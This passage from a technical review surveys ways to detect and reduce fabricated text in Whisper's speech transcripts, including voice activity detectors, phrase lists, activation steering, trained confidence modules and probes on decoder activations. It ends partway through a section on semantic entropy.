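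Three tests on UrbanSound8K, run with somewhat different settings, give a rough idea of how much each condition matters. Without a filter, Wang and colleagues found text for 99.97% of the clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports text for 76.1% with a filter that uses only the no-speech probability. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.0% with both conditions. So about 24% of the clips met the no-speech condition, but only about 4% also had an average log-probability low enough for the program to discard them. The second condition therefore seems to have let through about five in every six fabrications that the first would have caught.

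Dropping the second condition and lowering the threshold for $p$ works better for some versions of Whisper than for others. *Projection* tests four thresholds on the medium-sized version, with LibriSpeech audiobooks and three collections of environmental sounds.

| Threshold for $p$ | Non-speech clips with text | Speech clips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% |
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 0.14% |
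| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% |
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% |

For large-v3, however, a threshold of 0.5 still left text on 46.0% of the non-speech clips, compared with about 47% at 0.6.

### Filtering before and after transcription

A *voice activity detector* is a small, separate model that estimates, moment by moment, the probability that someone is speaking. A system can use one to remove audio without speech before it reaches the recognizer. The University of Amsterdam's *speech activity detection with Silero VAD*, a manual page for the phonetics program Praat, explains how a popular detector turns these probabilities into segments. With the standard threshold of 0.5, a segment ends only after the probability has stayed below 0.35 for a set minimum time. The program drops segments that are too short, joins those less than 0.2 seconds apart, and pads each end to avoid cutting off the edges of words.

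Another method checks the finished transcript against a list of phrases. *Investigation* built its list from Whisper's outputs for non-speech audio, keeping phrases that occurred more than four times and that a language model rated as unusual in ordinary English. The list therefore includes "thanks for watching" but not "thank you", "so" or "okay", which people often say. The program removes loops from the transcript, then deletes any listed phrases.

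The exclusions are sensible, but they leave most of the outputs off the list. The common expressions that the researchers name made up about 39% of all outputs, and another 33% were outputs that occurred only once, so at most 28% could have matched an entry on the list exactly.

To compare the two approaches, the researchers took recordings of speech and added up to 30 seconds of other sounds before or after it.

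| Treatment | Transcripts with loops or listed phrases | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper setting that skips silences over 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Phrase list and loop removal | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Silero detector, phrase list and loop removal | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The zeros are not evidence of success, because the researchers counted fabrications with the same list they used to delete them. Silero did better on word error rate, which is a fairer comparison. The word error rates also show that the choice of detector matters a great deal, since WebRTC left most of the errors in place.

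*Projection* reports a similar gap on recordings without speech. WhisperX, a transcription program with a built-in detector, reduced the average share of clips that produced text from about 47% to 5.2%, and it rejected none of the LibriSpeech recordings. A phrase list that the researchers built from one of the sound collections reduced the share only to 44%. The list had almost no effect on UrbanSound8K, where Whisper transcribes 55% of the clips as "so", according to Wang and colleagues.

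Wang and colleagues report that the detector Silero classified only 61% of clips correctly on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, so up to about 40% of such noise could still reach the recognizer. A phrase list is a useful second check on those clips. Zolkepli compiled a much longer list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages and found that 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on audio without speech matched an entry exactly. The share was around 20% on clips from the same sources that contained speech. A match is therefore much stronger evidence once a detector has found no speech.

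Some hosted services offer filters. Google Cloud's Chirp 3 can measure how loud speech is relative to the background and pass on only audio above a chosen threshold. Google recommends thresholds from 10 (high sensitivity) to 100 (very low sensitivity) with noise removal on, and from 0.5 to 5 with it off. A higher threshold requires people to speak louder, and developers have to adjust it for their own recordings. AssemblyAI's *Speech Threshold* describes a cruder filter that rejects a whole file if the share of speech in it is too low. The service returns an error message with the measured share, so the customer can see why there is no transcript. It needs at least 30 seconds of audio to measure the share reliably.

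### Changing the network

Wang and colleagues tried to stop Whisper itself from producing text when there is no speech by finding the parts of its decoder responsible. Each decoder layer has 20 attention heads, components that weigh the earlier tokens when the network predicts the next one. Switching off three heads in every layer reduced the share of UrbanSound8K clips with text from 99.97% to 24.1%, but it also increased errors on speech. They therefore switched the heads back on and trained only those three heads in each layer, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, produced text for 15.5% of the clips and was almost as accurate on audiobooks as the original. When they trained the whole decoder in the same way, it produced text for only 0.01% of the clips, but its word error rate on speech was 100%.

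Calm-Whisper's 15.5% is probably optimistic, because Wang and colleagues used the same UrbanSound8K clips both to choose the three heads and the amount of training and to run the final test.

*Steering* leaves the network's weights alone and changes its internal activations while it runs. Aparin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of Whisper's encoder as a long list of features, of which only 50 are active at a time. They trained a classifier to predict from these features which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's rule for silence, then picked the ten features with the most influence on the prediction. During transcription, they shifted each of the ten:

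$$z_j' = z_j + \alpha\, s_j\, \bar{z}_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\bar{z}_j$ is its average, $s_j$ is +1 or −1 depending on which direction discourages fabrication, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On 26,963 non-speech clips, steering at two layers reduced the share that got past the rule from 86.88% to 27.33%.

That setting made Chinese transcription much worse. The character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of words, rose from 9.3% to 59.9% on one test set. Aparin and colleagues suggest this happened because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech. Steering only the last layer worked nearly as well on non-speech clips (29.0%) and did less harm to English, but the Chinese error rate was still 42.9%.

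The *Projection* method changes the decoder's activations instead. Its developers compared non-speech clips for which Whisper wrote text with clips that it correctly left empty, and found four directions in which the activations differed most. They then removed the part of each activation $h$ that lay along those directions, which form the rows of a matrix $B$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^\top)B$$

This raises the no-speech probability on non-speech audio, so a simple threshold rejects more of it. A gated version makes the change only when Whisper already gives the clip a no-speech probability of at least 0.05, which leaves most ordinary speech untouched.

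All three groups tested Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K and on LibriSpeech's two audiobook test sets. Their starting figures differ because the groups filtered and counted outputs differently.

| Method | UrbanSound8K clips with text | Word error rate, easier audiobooks | Word error rate, harder audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm-Whisper, heads switched off | 99.97% → 24.1% | 2.1% → 3.6% | 4.1% → 6.0% |
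| Calm-Whisper, heads retrained | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.1% → 2.2% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Steering, last layer | 96.0% → 30.7% | 2.1% → 2.4% | 4.0% → 4.9% |
| Steering, two layers | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.1% → 3.7% | 4.0% → 7.6% |
| Projection, gated | 76.1% → 2.7% | 4.1% → 6.2% | 5.9% → 6.6% |
| Projection, always on | 76.1% → 0.9% | 4.1% → 13.0% | 5.9% → 13.1% |

Calm-Whisper harmed speech recognition least, and projection removed the most fabrications. But WhisperX's detector did nearly as well as gated projection across the three sound collections (5.2% against 4.1%), and WhisperX had lower word error rates than unmodified Whisper. The case for projection is therefore weak for anyone who can run a detector.

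Zolkepli trained Whisper large-v3 to output stock phrases only when someone says them. The training data combined non-speech audio, paired with empty transcripts, and 22,845 synthetic recordings of voices saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version produced text for one of the 42 room-tone clips (2.4%), compared with 61.9% for the original model. It also recovered 82.7% of the phrases when they were spoken, up from 69.8%.

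An otherwise identical version trained without the spoken phrases wrote words for only 15.0% of 4,421 difficult real clips that a detector had classified as free of speech, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with them. However, it recovered only 51.1% of spoken phrases. The version trained with the phrases was better balanced, but its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

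Zolkepli also found that training the attention components alone had little effect, and that the network did not learn to stop until he trained its feed-forward layers too. This seems to conflict with Calm-Whisper's success, though the two studies used different training data and test clips.

### Speech thrown away as silence

All these methods can discard real speech. Gated projection rejected 2.9% of the easier audiobook recordings with Whisper large-v3 and 10.0% of the harder ones with Whisper medium. Unmodified Whisper rejected at most 0.3%. The recordings are of people reading clearly, so the losses could be much larger for someone who is ill, far from the microphone or speaking very quietly.

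Whispered speech is an especially hard case. The vocal folds don't vibrate, so a whisper has no pitch and sounds much like noise. A recognizer sensitive enough to pick up whispers is therefore more likely to transcribe noise as words. *Whisper-Aware LLM*, whose title refers to whispering and not to OpenAI's model, describes an August 2026 recognizer designed to do well on both. A small added network tries to predict the pitch of the voice at each moment $t$, and the size of its error $e(t)$ determines a confidence score:

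$$c(t) = 1 - \min\left(\frac{e(t)}{e_{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

The language model that writes the transcript gives less weight to low-confidence moments. It also receives a summary of the whole clip's sound quality, placed before the audio like an instruction.

This recognizer produced text for 4.5% of 1,000 noise clips, compared with 25.2% to 35.5% for four competing recognizers. Its character error rate on whispered Mandarin was 1.31%, compared with 1.58% for the best competitor. FunASR's rate was 19.5% on whispers but only 0.72% on normal speech. Every character in a rejected whisper would count as an error, so this recognizer cannot have rejected many whispers in this test.

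It is less clear why the recognizer stayed silent on noise. The researchers credit the summary of sound quality, but they measured its separate effect only on whispered speech. The 200 hours of pure noise in the later training stages may also have helped. Some of the 1,000 clips contained very faint speech under heavy noise, and the researchers counted an empty transcript as correct for these, so a recognizer could improve its score by ignoring barely audible speech.

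Disordered speech may be at risk for other reasons. Someone with aphasia may pause for a long time, say one word and pause again. A detector that drops short segments could remove the word, and a service that rejects files with little speech could reject the whole recording. Repeated speech may also be lost. The Malay version of Whisper that was best at ignoring noise in Zolkepli's tests returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was deliberately repeated. No one has published results for any of these remedies on speakers with aphasia, even though Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper fabricates text more often for them.

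### Fabrications within speech

If a method works on audio without speech, that is some evidence that it can also prevent fabrications in recordings of speech when a long stretch without speech causes them. *Investigation* found loops or listed phrases in 0.3% of transcripts when one second of non-speech sound was added to a recording of speech, and in 44.5% when 30 seconds were added. Removing the added sound with Silero prevented nearly all of these.

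A check for speech is much less useful for catching an invented sentence in the middle of a conversation. Whisper applies its rule to a whole window, so if someone speaks in the window, the no-speech probability should be low and the program keeps all the text, including anything invented. A voice activity detector has a similar limit, because the recognizer can still invent a sentence when it transcribes the speech the detector passes on. Cutting out pauses would probably have prevented some of the fabrications in Koenecke and colleagues' interviews, but the link they found between pauses and fabrication was modest.

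Phrase lists are also much less useful for speech with added sounds. Most of the fabrications that *Investigation* detected in such audio were loops, and only 14% to 28% included a phrase from the list.

The methods that change the network might also reduce fabrications within speech, but their developers have not shown this. Wang and colleagues and Aparin and colleagues counted fabrications only on non-speech clips, and on speech they measured only overall error rates. An unchanged error rate on audiobooks is little evidence either way, since Whisper rarely fabricates text there. Barański and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier remedies, which researchers had tested only on non-speech audio or artificially corrupted speech.

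In *Listen Like a Teacher*, Tripathi, Menon and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Whisper on noisy speech to imitate the internal behaviour of another version that received the clean originals. They report fewer fabrications and lower word error rates on noisy speech. To detect the fabrications that remain in real speech, Jasiński and colleagues got better results from the decoder's internal activations than from the transcript's text.

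## Training a detector to judge the transcript

Checking whether the audio contains speech cannot catch a sentence that a recognizer invents in the middle of a conversation, and token probabilities often don't reveal it either. Researchers have therefore trained separate detectors on transcripts with known errors. A detector can use the audio, the text, the recognizer's scores or its activations (the numbers that each layer of the network computes). Most detectors for speech recognition estimate whether each word is correct, so they treat mishearings and fabrications alike, but a newer group looks only for fabrications.

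### Confidence estimation modules

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, attached a small network called a *confidence estimation module* to a finished recognizer. For each token $y_t$, the module receives the attention mechanism's summary of the relevant audio, $a_t$, the decoder's internal state, $d_t$, and a list of numbers that represents the token, $e(y_t)$. One layer of 256 units combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

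$$p_t = \sigma\bigl(\text{FC}(a_t,\, d_t,\, e(y_t))\bigr)$$

To get labels, the researchers generated eight candidate transcripts for each recording and aligned each one with the correct transcript. A token that matched got the label 1, and a substituted or added token got 0. If the correct text is "A B C D" and the recognizer writes "A C C D", the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1. Training then minimizes the binary cross-entropy between the labels $c_t$ and the scores:

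$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(c_t \ln p_t + (1-c_t)\ln(1-p_t)\bigr)$$

This loss penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong token adds 0.69 to the sum if its score is 0.5 and 4.6 if its score is 0.99. The recognizer's weights stay fixed while the detector trains, so its transcripts don't change. A recognizer makes few errors on the recordings it was trained on, so Li and colleagues blanked out parts of the audio to produce more errors.

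On audiobooks, some wrong tokens had probabilities so close to 1 that raising the threshold sometimes increased the error rate of accepted utterances. The module largely removed this problem. After the researchers rescaled both scores on held-out recordings, normalized cross-entropy for words was 0.35 with the module and 0.27 with token probabilities. Adding a separate language model made the transcripts more accurate but lowered the figure for token probabilities to 0.10, while the module's figure barely changed, at 0.34.

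### Word pieces

Labelling each token separately causes errors when a word can be split in several ways. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Word-Level Confidence for Subword End-to-End ASR*, give the example of a recognizer that outputs "morning" as "mor" and "ning" when the reference splits it into "morn" and "ing". The word is right, but the alignment marks both tokens wrong, so the module is trained to assign low confidence to a correct word.

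Qiu and colleagues compared whole words instead and trained the module only on its score for the last token of each word. They also added attention so that this score could draw on the word's earlier tokens and the audio. On Google voice searches, the AUC for separating right words from wrong ones rose from 0.885 to 0.928. It reached 0.941 when the module could also compare eight candidate transcripts.

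Google's researchers used these scores to decide when a phone should send a recording to a slower recognizer on a server. At one threshold, the phone handled 87% of voice searches itself but only 53% of map queries with rare place names. Combining the two recognizers this way gave a word error rate of 9.6% on the map queries, compared with 17.9% for the phone alone and 9.7% for the server alone.

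Wang, Soltau and colleagues (2021), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for RNN Transducers*, handled word pieces more simply, by labelling every token of a wrong word as wrong and averaging the token scores. This labelling also gave the module more examples of errors. They tested the method on medical dictation, where a misheard drug name could harm a patient.

| Score | Normalized cross-entropy | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve, wrong words |
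|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Token probability, temperature 2 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Trained module | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Wang and colleagues warn that the AUC overstates performance because correct words dominate it. The last column focuses on the wrong words, which a medical editor needs to find. Even on that measure, the trained module did more than twice as well as temperature scaling.

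### Predicting missing words

A score attached to each written word can't reveal an omission. Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence*, added an output that predicts how many words are missing from each gap in the transcript, including before the first word and after the last. It treats the number missing from gap $j$ as a Poisson variable, a standard choice for counts, with mean $\mu_j$:

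$$P(E_j = k) = \frac{\mu_j^{\,k}\,e^{-\mu_j}}{k!}$$

If the predicted mean is 0.2, the probability that at least one word is missing is 18%. Adding up the means gives the expected number of omissions, $\hat{D}$. With the expected numbers of added words, $\hat{I}$, and substituted words, $\hat{S}$, the system can estimate the word error rate of a transcript of $L$ words:

$$\widehat{\text{WER}} = \frac{\hat{D}+\hat{I}+\hat{S}}{L+\hat{D}-\hat{I}}$$

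The denominator estimates how many words the speaker said. Suppose a ten-word transcript has an expected 2 omissions, 0.5 added words and 1 substitution. The estimated error rate is 30%, but leaving out the omissions would lower it to 16%.

On voice searches, predicting omissions slightly reduced the typical error in an utterance's estimated accuracy, from 0.226 to 0.216. These errors don't measure how many missing words the system located.

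The researchers also trained a version to predict omissions and whether the whole utterance was correct. In one synthetic recording of an address, the recognizer wrote "absolut" in place of "upsal at". A module trained only on words gave "absolut" a score of 0.62, while the new version gave it 0.24. The next word was also wrong, but its score fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

### A much smaller module

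*Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) describes a module with only about 600 adjustable weights. It uses eight numbers from the recognizer's search: the token's score and rank, the total scores of the tokens before and after it, and the four highest scores at that step. It doesn't need the recognizer's internal activations.

The rank helps because the search picks the transcript with the best total score, which may include tokens that were not the most probable at their step. A token with rank $r$ can't have a probability above $1/r$, since at least $r$ tokens, including itself, are at least that probable. A correct token that ranked second therefore can't have a probability above 0.5, however well it fits the rest of the sentence.

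On audiobooks, the module reduced the expected calibration error for tokens from 1.75% to 0.30%, but the AUC barely changed (0.919 to 0.923). For whole words, the AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.899. The module is therefore better for estimating accuracy than for finding errors.

The module also depended heavily on matching training data. On sentences read by volunteers, the recognizer's word error rate was 45.8% and the module's calibration error for tokens was 9.5%. After Jia and Van hamme trained the module on 20,000 recordings from that collection, its calibration error fell to 2.3%. Their test did not cover words the recognizer omitted.

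### Fine-tuning Whisper to score words

Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, turned a copy of Whisper into a detector. The researchers replaced the last layer of Whisper's decoder, which normally gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that turns the decoder's internal state $h_i$ for each token into a single score:

$$c(t_i) = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

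The detector receives the audio and a finished transcript, and each word gets the score of its last token. The researchers trained the decoder on about 1,700 hours of English sentences read by volunteers, with right-or-wrong labels made by aligning transcripts with the correct text. They made a tiny version with 39 million weights and a large one, and compared both with a 96-million-weight module of the kind Qiu and colleagues designed. The table shows the AUC for separating right words from wrong ones in Whisper's transcripts.

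| Test audio | Token probability | Confidence module | Tiny Whisper detector | Large Whisper detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Audiobooks, easier | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Dinner-party conversations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Parliamentary speech | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Italian audiobooks | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

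The large detector had the highest AUC on all nine test sets, eight of which came from outside the training collection. The confidence module did worse than token probabilities on five of those eight, so a trained score can be worse than an untrained one on unfamiliar audio. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute their detector's better performance to Whisper's large and varied original training data.

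The weak result on parliamentary speech may be partly due to errors in the reference transcripts. Lebryk and colleagues found mistakes in many of them, so the test probably counted some correct words as wrong.

The detector also worked on another company's recognizer without further training. On the harder audiobooks, its AUC was 0.938, compared with 0.862 for the company's own confidence scores. The tiny version did worse than the company's scores, with an AUC of 0.821. The detector needs only the audio and the transcript, so customers of a hosted service that returns no token probabilities could still use it.

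The results of these tests don't show separately how well the detectors catch fabrications. Whisper is unlikely to invent text when transcribing volunteers who read sentences aloud, so the training data probably contained few fabrications. A copy of Whisper might also give high scores to the stock phrases that the original learned from captions.

### Looking for fabrications in Whisper's decoder

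A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained probes on Whisper large-v3's decoder at the moment it finishes a transcript. They used 150 audiobook transcripts with no errors and the 200 with the highest word error rates. A probe on layer 22 told the two groups apart with 93.4% accuracy. The same method reached 88.1% on sentences read by volunteers. For Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model, the best figures were 70.2% on the audiobooks and 83.6% on the volunteers' sentences.

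The probe must mostly have learned to recognize very poor transcripts, although Glazer and colleagues describe the task as detecting hallucinations. Few of the 200 bad transcripts can have contained hallucinations, because Atwany and colleagues found fabrications in only 0.3% of Whisper's audiobook transcripts, which would be about eight in a test set of 2,620 recordings. The probe also never had to judge transcripts with only one or two errors.

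Barański and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on HALAS, the earnings-call clips that annotators labelled by listening. The probe detected 49.1% of the fabrications, with 57.8% precision and an F1 of 53.1%. Its accuracy was 87.1%, only slightly above the roughly 85% from flagging nothing. Combining layers 2, 13 and 23 raised F1 to 56.1%.

Jasiński and colleagues then compared several kinds of detector on the same data. Some used the correct transcript, which is available in a test but not for a new recording.

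| Detector | Needs the correct transcript | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three built-in scores | no | 23.6% |
| Language model (Gemini 3.0 Flash) | no | 32.8% |
| Text features | no | 37.7% |
| Recurrent classifier on decoder activations | no | 62.1% |
| Language model (Gemini 3.0 Flash) | yes | 58.7% |
| Text features | yes | 62.8% |
| Text features and decoder activations combined | yes | 68.3% |

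The built-in scores are the average log-probability, the compression ratio and the no-speech probability. A classifier that combined all three had a lower F1 than flagging every clip in the test, which would have given about 26%.

The text features that don't need a correct transcript include the number of characters per second, how improbable the text is under an older language model, and how well the words align with the audio. None was a strong signal alone, though characters per second did best, with an AUC of 0.68, because invented text can be too long for the time available. A list of phrases that Whisper often invents had an AUC of 0.78 when the detector could check whether the phrase was in the correct transcript, but only 0.54 when it couldn't, because people on earnings calls often do say phrases like "thank you".

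The language model had the same difficulty. Its F1 was 49.3% with the correct transcript, 56.2% when it was also given a list of Whisper's common hallucinations, and 58.7% when ten worked examples were added. Without the correct transcript, it had to judge from the text alone, and a fluent hallucination can look just like something a person said.

The recurrent classifier processes the decoder's activations token by token in both directions, so it can learn patterns that develop over a transcript. It performed almost as well as the text features that used the correct transcript, but it needs only the recording and access to Whisper's activations. Its precision would be far lower on ordinary recordings, where fabrications are much rarer.

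The published paper also reports an F1 of 65.5% for this classifier and calls it a test result. However, the same precision, recall and AUC appear in its table of cross-validation results, which come from the training clips. Its comparison on the test clips and its conclusion both give an F1 of 62.1%, so 62.1% is the figure to use.

The combined detector uses the probabilities from the text features and the recurrent classifier, plus the length of the recording. It found about as many fabrications as the recurrent classifier alone (65.7% against 66.7%), with higher precision (71.0% against 58.1%). The published figures imply that the share of clips without fabrications that were wrongly flagged fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. The combined detector can't run on new recordings because some of its text features need the correct transcript. It could still help researchers label test data, since they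 often have correct transcripts for it. A version limited to the text features that don't need a correct transcript would work on new recordings, but those features were much weaker.

### Where the signal lies and what the detectors miss

Jasiński and colleagues trained a simple probe on each of the decoder's 32 layers. Probes on the middle layers performed best and similarly to each other, with AUCs of up to 0.82. Those on the first six and last five layers were clearly worse. The last layers are closest to the choice of the next token, which may help explain why token probabilities carry less of this information.

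Averaging the activations over a transcript worked better than taking their highest values. The researchers concluded that a fabrication shifts the decoder's activations broadly rather than in an isolated spike. Corpataux and colleagues, by contrast, found sudden local drops in token probability. Both results can be true, since one concerns activations and the other probabilities.

For audio without speech, useful information appears even earlier, in the encoder that processes the sound. Aparin and colleagues found that a simple classifier on the encoder's activations could predict which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's rule for silence, and that deeper layers gave better predictions. Glazer and colleagues could separate speech from non-speech perfectly on a set of 800 clips using any decoder layer from 10 to 28. Whisper still wrote words for the non-speech clips, even though this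 information was present in the network.

The HALAS detectors did worst on short fabrications. Jasiński and colleagues compared the recurrent classifier, the text features and the language model. All three caught the same 39% of the fabrications, mainly those several words long, and all three missed another 12%, almost all of them single function words such as "was" or "The". Even a correct transcript doesn't settle these cases, because it shows that "was" is an extra word but not whether some sound in the recording resembled it.

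On one-word fabrications, recall was 67% for the text features, 59% for the recurrent classifier and 40% for the language model. The recurrent classifier's recall rose to 75% on recordings longer than eight seconds. This is encouraging, because an invented sentence usually does more harm than an invented word such as "was". However, a single extra "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and the researchers did not report recall by severity.

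The recurrent classifier also flags whole clips without marking which words were invented, so withholding a flagged clip would discard its accurate words too.

### Other audio, other tasks and other recognizers

Detectors often do worse on audio unlike their training data. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* tests this in detail on two speech language models, Voxtral-3B and Qwen2-Audio. When the transcript is correct, the attention of some heads moves steadily forward through the audio as the text progresses, but during a fabrication it can return to the start of the recording and stay there.

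*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* measures this with four features for each head. One is the share of attention on the audio instead of the text already written:

$$\text{audio ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{audio}}}{A_{\text{audio}} + A_{\text{text}}}$$

One feature measures how similar the attention to the audio is from one token to the next. The similarity is high when attention stops moving. Two others measure how widely a head spreads its attention over the audio and over the text. A logistic regression combines the features into one score.

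The researchers trained the detectors on parliamentary speech. On new recordings of the same kind, the audio ratio alone achieved an F1 of 0.64 for Voxtral, compared with 0.42 for average token entropy. The gain for Qwen2-Audio was smaller, from 0.50 to 0.56. On telephone calls, the best attention detector for Qwen2-Audio had an F1 of only 0.45, while a simple measure based on token probabilities reached 0.58.

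The threshold caused most of the drop in performance on the calls. The area under the precision-recall curve for Qwen2-Audio was about as high on the calls as on the parliamentary speech, so the detector still ranked transcripts fairly well. But scores were generally higher on the calls, so the old threshold flagged most calls. A user could probably recover much of the lost performance by choosing a new threshold on labelled calls. Using fewer features also helped. For Voxtral, a detector with 99 features had an area of 0.64 on the calls, compared with 0.55 for one with all 3,840.

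Detectors transferred much less well from transcription to translation. Those trained on transcripts flagged 84% of Voxtral's translations and 90% of Qwen2-Audio's, although the researchers had labelled only 5% as hallucinations. Detectors trained on translations did better but still found fewer than a third of the hallucinations. The most useful attention heads for the two tasks overlapped by only 8% to 32%. The labels may explain part of the failure, because the researchers defined hallucination differently for each task.

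How well a detector works on other recognizers depends on its inputs. Barański and colleagues trained classifiers on seven text measures, such as word error rate and similarity of meaning, for the seven recognizers in HALAS. The average AUC was 0.829 when they trained on the target recognizer's own transcripts and 0.828 when they trained only on the other six, so fabrications look similar across recognizers on these measures. But most of the measures require a correct transcript for comparison. Activations are specific to one network, so a probe trained on Whisper can't be applied directly to another recognizer.

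### Invented names and dates in long answers

Language models that answer questions also invent details, and researchers have built probes to detect this token by token. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for invented entities such as names, dates and citations. Unlike a transcript, which has to match its recording, these entities have to match facts about the world.

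To get labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and check each entity in thousands of long answers. A person checked 50 of the entities and agreed with 84% of the labels. In another test, the researchers inserted errors, and the labelling system found 80.6% of them but wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as errors. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

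The simplest probe gives each token a score from the activations in one late layer. Its training has to allow for entities that are only partly wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be false. The loss therefore combines a term for every token with one for the highest score in each entity $s$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

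BCE is the binary cross-entropy, $y$ is the label, and $w_i$ gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of other tokens. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later needs only one high score to identify an invented entity.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a version trained together with small additions to the model's layers reached 0.90. The token-probability measures and a more compute-intensive method that compares the meanings of several answers reached about 0.71. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the better probe detected 72% of the invented entities.

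These probes transferred well between language models. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's answers through another model with its own probe, the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUC on its own model's answers. But on long answers, probes trained on short trivia answers had AUCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

The researchers say the probes are not reliable enough for practical use. When they made the model abstain whenever a token's score was too high, reducing invented answers meaningfully also eliminated about half the correct ones. The probes can also miss false statements about real things, such as a claim that credits a real scientist with someone else's discovery.

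Later work has had mixed results. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained similar probes for Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of annotations. Across four datasets, its simple probe had AUCs from 0.83 to 0.96, but its recall at a 10% false-alarm rate ranged from 17% to 74%. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) notes that several earlier probes generalized poorly to other tasks or datasets.

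*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where an entity begins and ends and another to judge whether it is invented. Two more probes grade the model's attempts to correct or retract the entity. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) labels each token as the start of an invented passage, a continuation of one, or safe. In two of its test sets, 29% and 59% of the tokens belong to invented passages. High precision on such data would not hold for transcripts in which inventions are rare.

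### What the detectors cost

Labels for whether words are correct are easier to obtain than labels for whether they are fabricated. A program can produce correctness labels from any recording with an accurate transcript by aligning that transcript with the recognizer's output, whereas fabrication labels usually require people to listen to the recording.

| Detector | What it needs from the recognizer | Labels | If the recognizer changes |
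|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence estimation module | activations and token scores | transcribed speech | train again |
| Jia and Van hamme's module | scores from the search | transcribed speech | train again |
| Fine-tuned Whisper | transcript only | transcribed speech | worked on one other recognizer unchanged |
| Recurrent classifier | decoder activations | fabrications marked by listeners | label new transcripts and train again |

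Detectors vary widely in how long they take to train and run. *Accurate and Reliable Confidence Estimation Based on Non-Autoregressive End-to-End Speech Recognition System* (2023) reports that its confidence module took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor and that the result is sensitive to the training settings. Jia and Van hamme's module trains in a few minutes and adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per utterance. The large fine-tuned Whisper is much slower to run because it has to process every recording again.

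A fabrication detector needs new labels when the recognizer changes, because annotators marked the invented words in the old recognizer's transcripts and the new one will make different errors on the same audio. Detection is also harder with hosted services, which don't normally provide activations and can replace a model at any time.

A separate model that checks finished transcripts would not need access to the recognizer's internals and would avoid much of the retraining. Aggarwal and colleagues showed that this approach can detect wrong words, and Obeso and colleagues showed that it can detect invented entities in text. To detect fabricated speech, a developer could run a hosted service's transcript through Whisper's decoder and apply a detector to the resulting activations, but Jasiński and colleagues tested their detector only on transcripts that Whisper had generated.

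## Comparing several outputs for the same input

A trained detector needs labelled errors, and the best detectors of fabrications also need the recognizer's activations. A developer who has neither can run the same input several times and compare the outputs. Guesses should vary between runs, while outputs well supported by the input should recur. Koenecke and colleagues relied on this idea when they ran Whisper twice. A developer can also give the same input to different models, which are unlikely to fabricate the same sentence by chance.

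### Semantic entropy

Simply counting different outputs works badly for questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a score that depends only on how much the answers vary in meaning. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers from one model at a temperature of 1, so that they can vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
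2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

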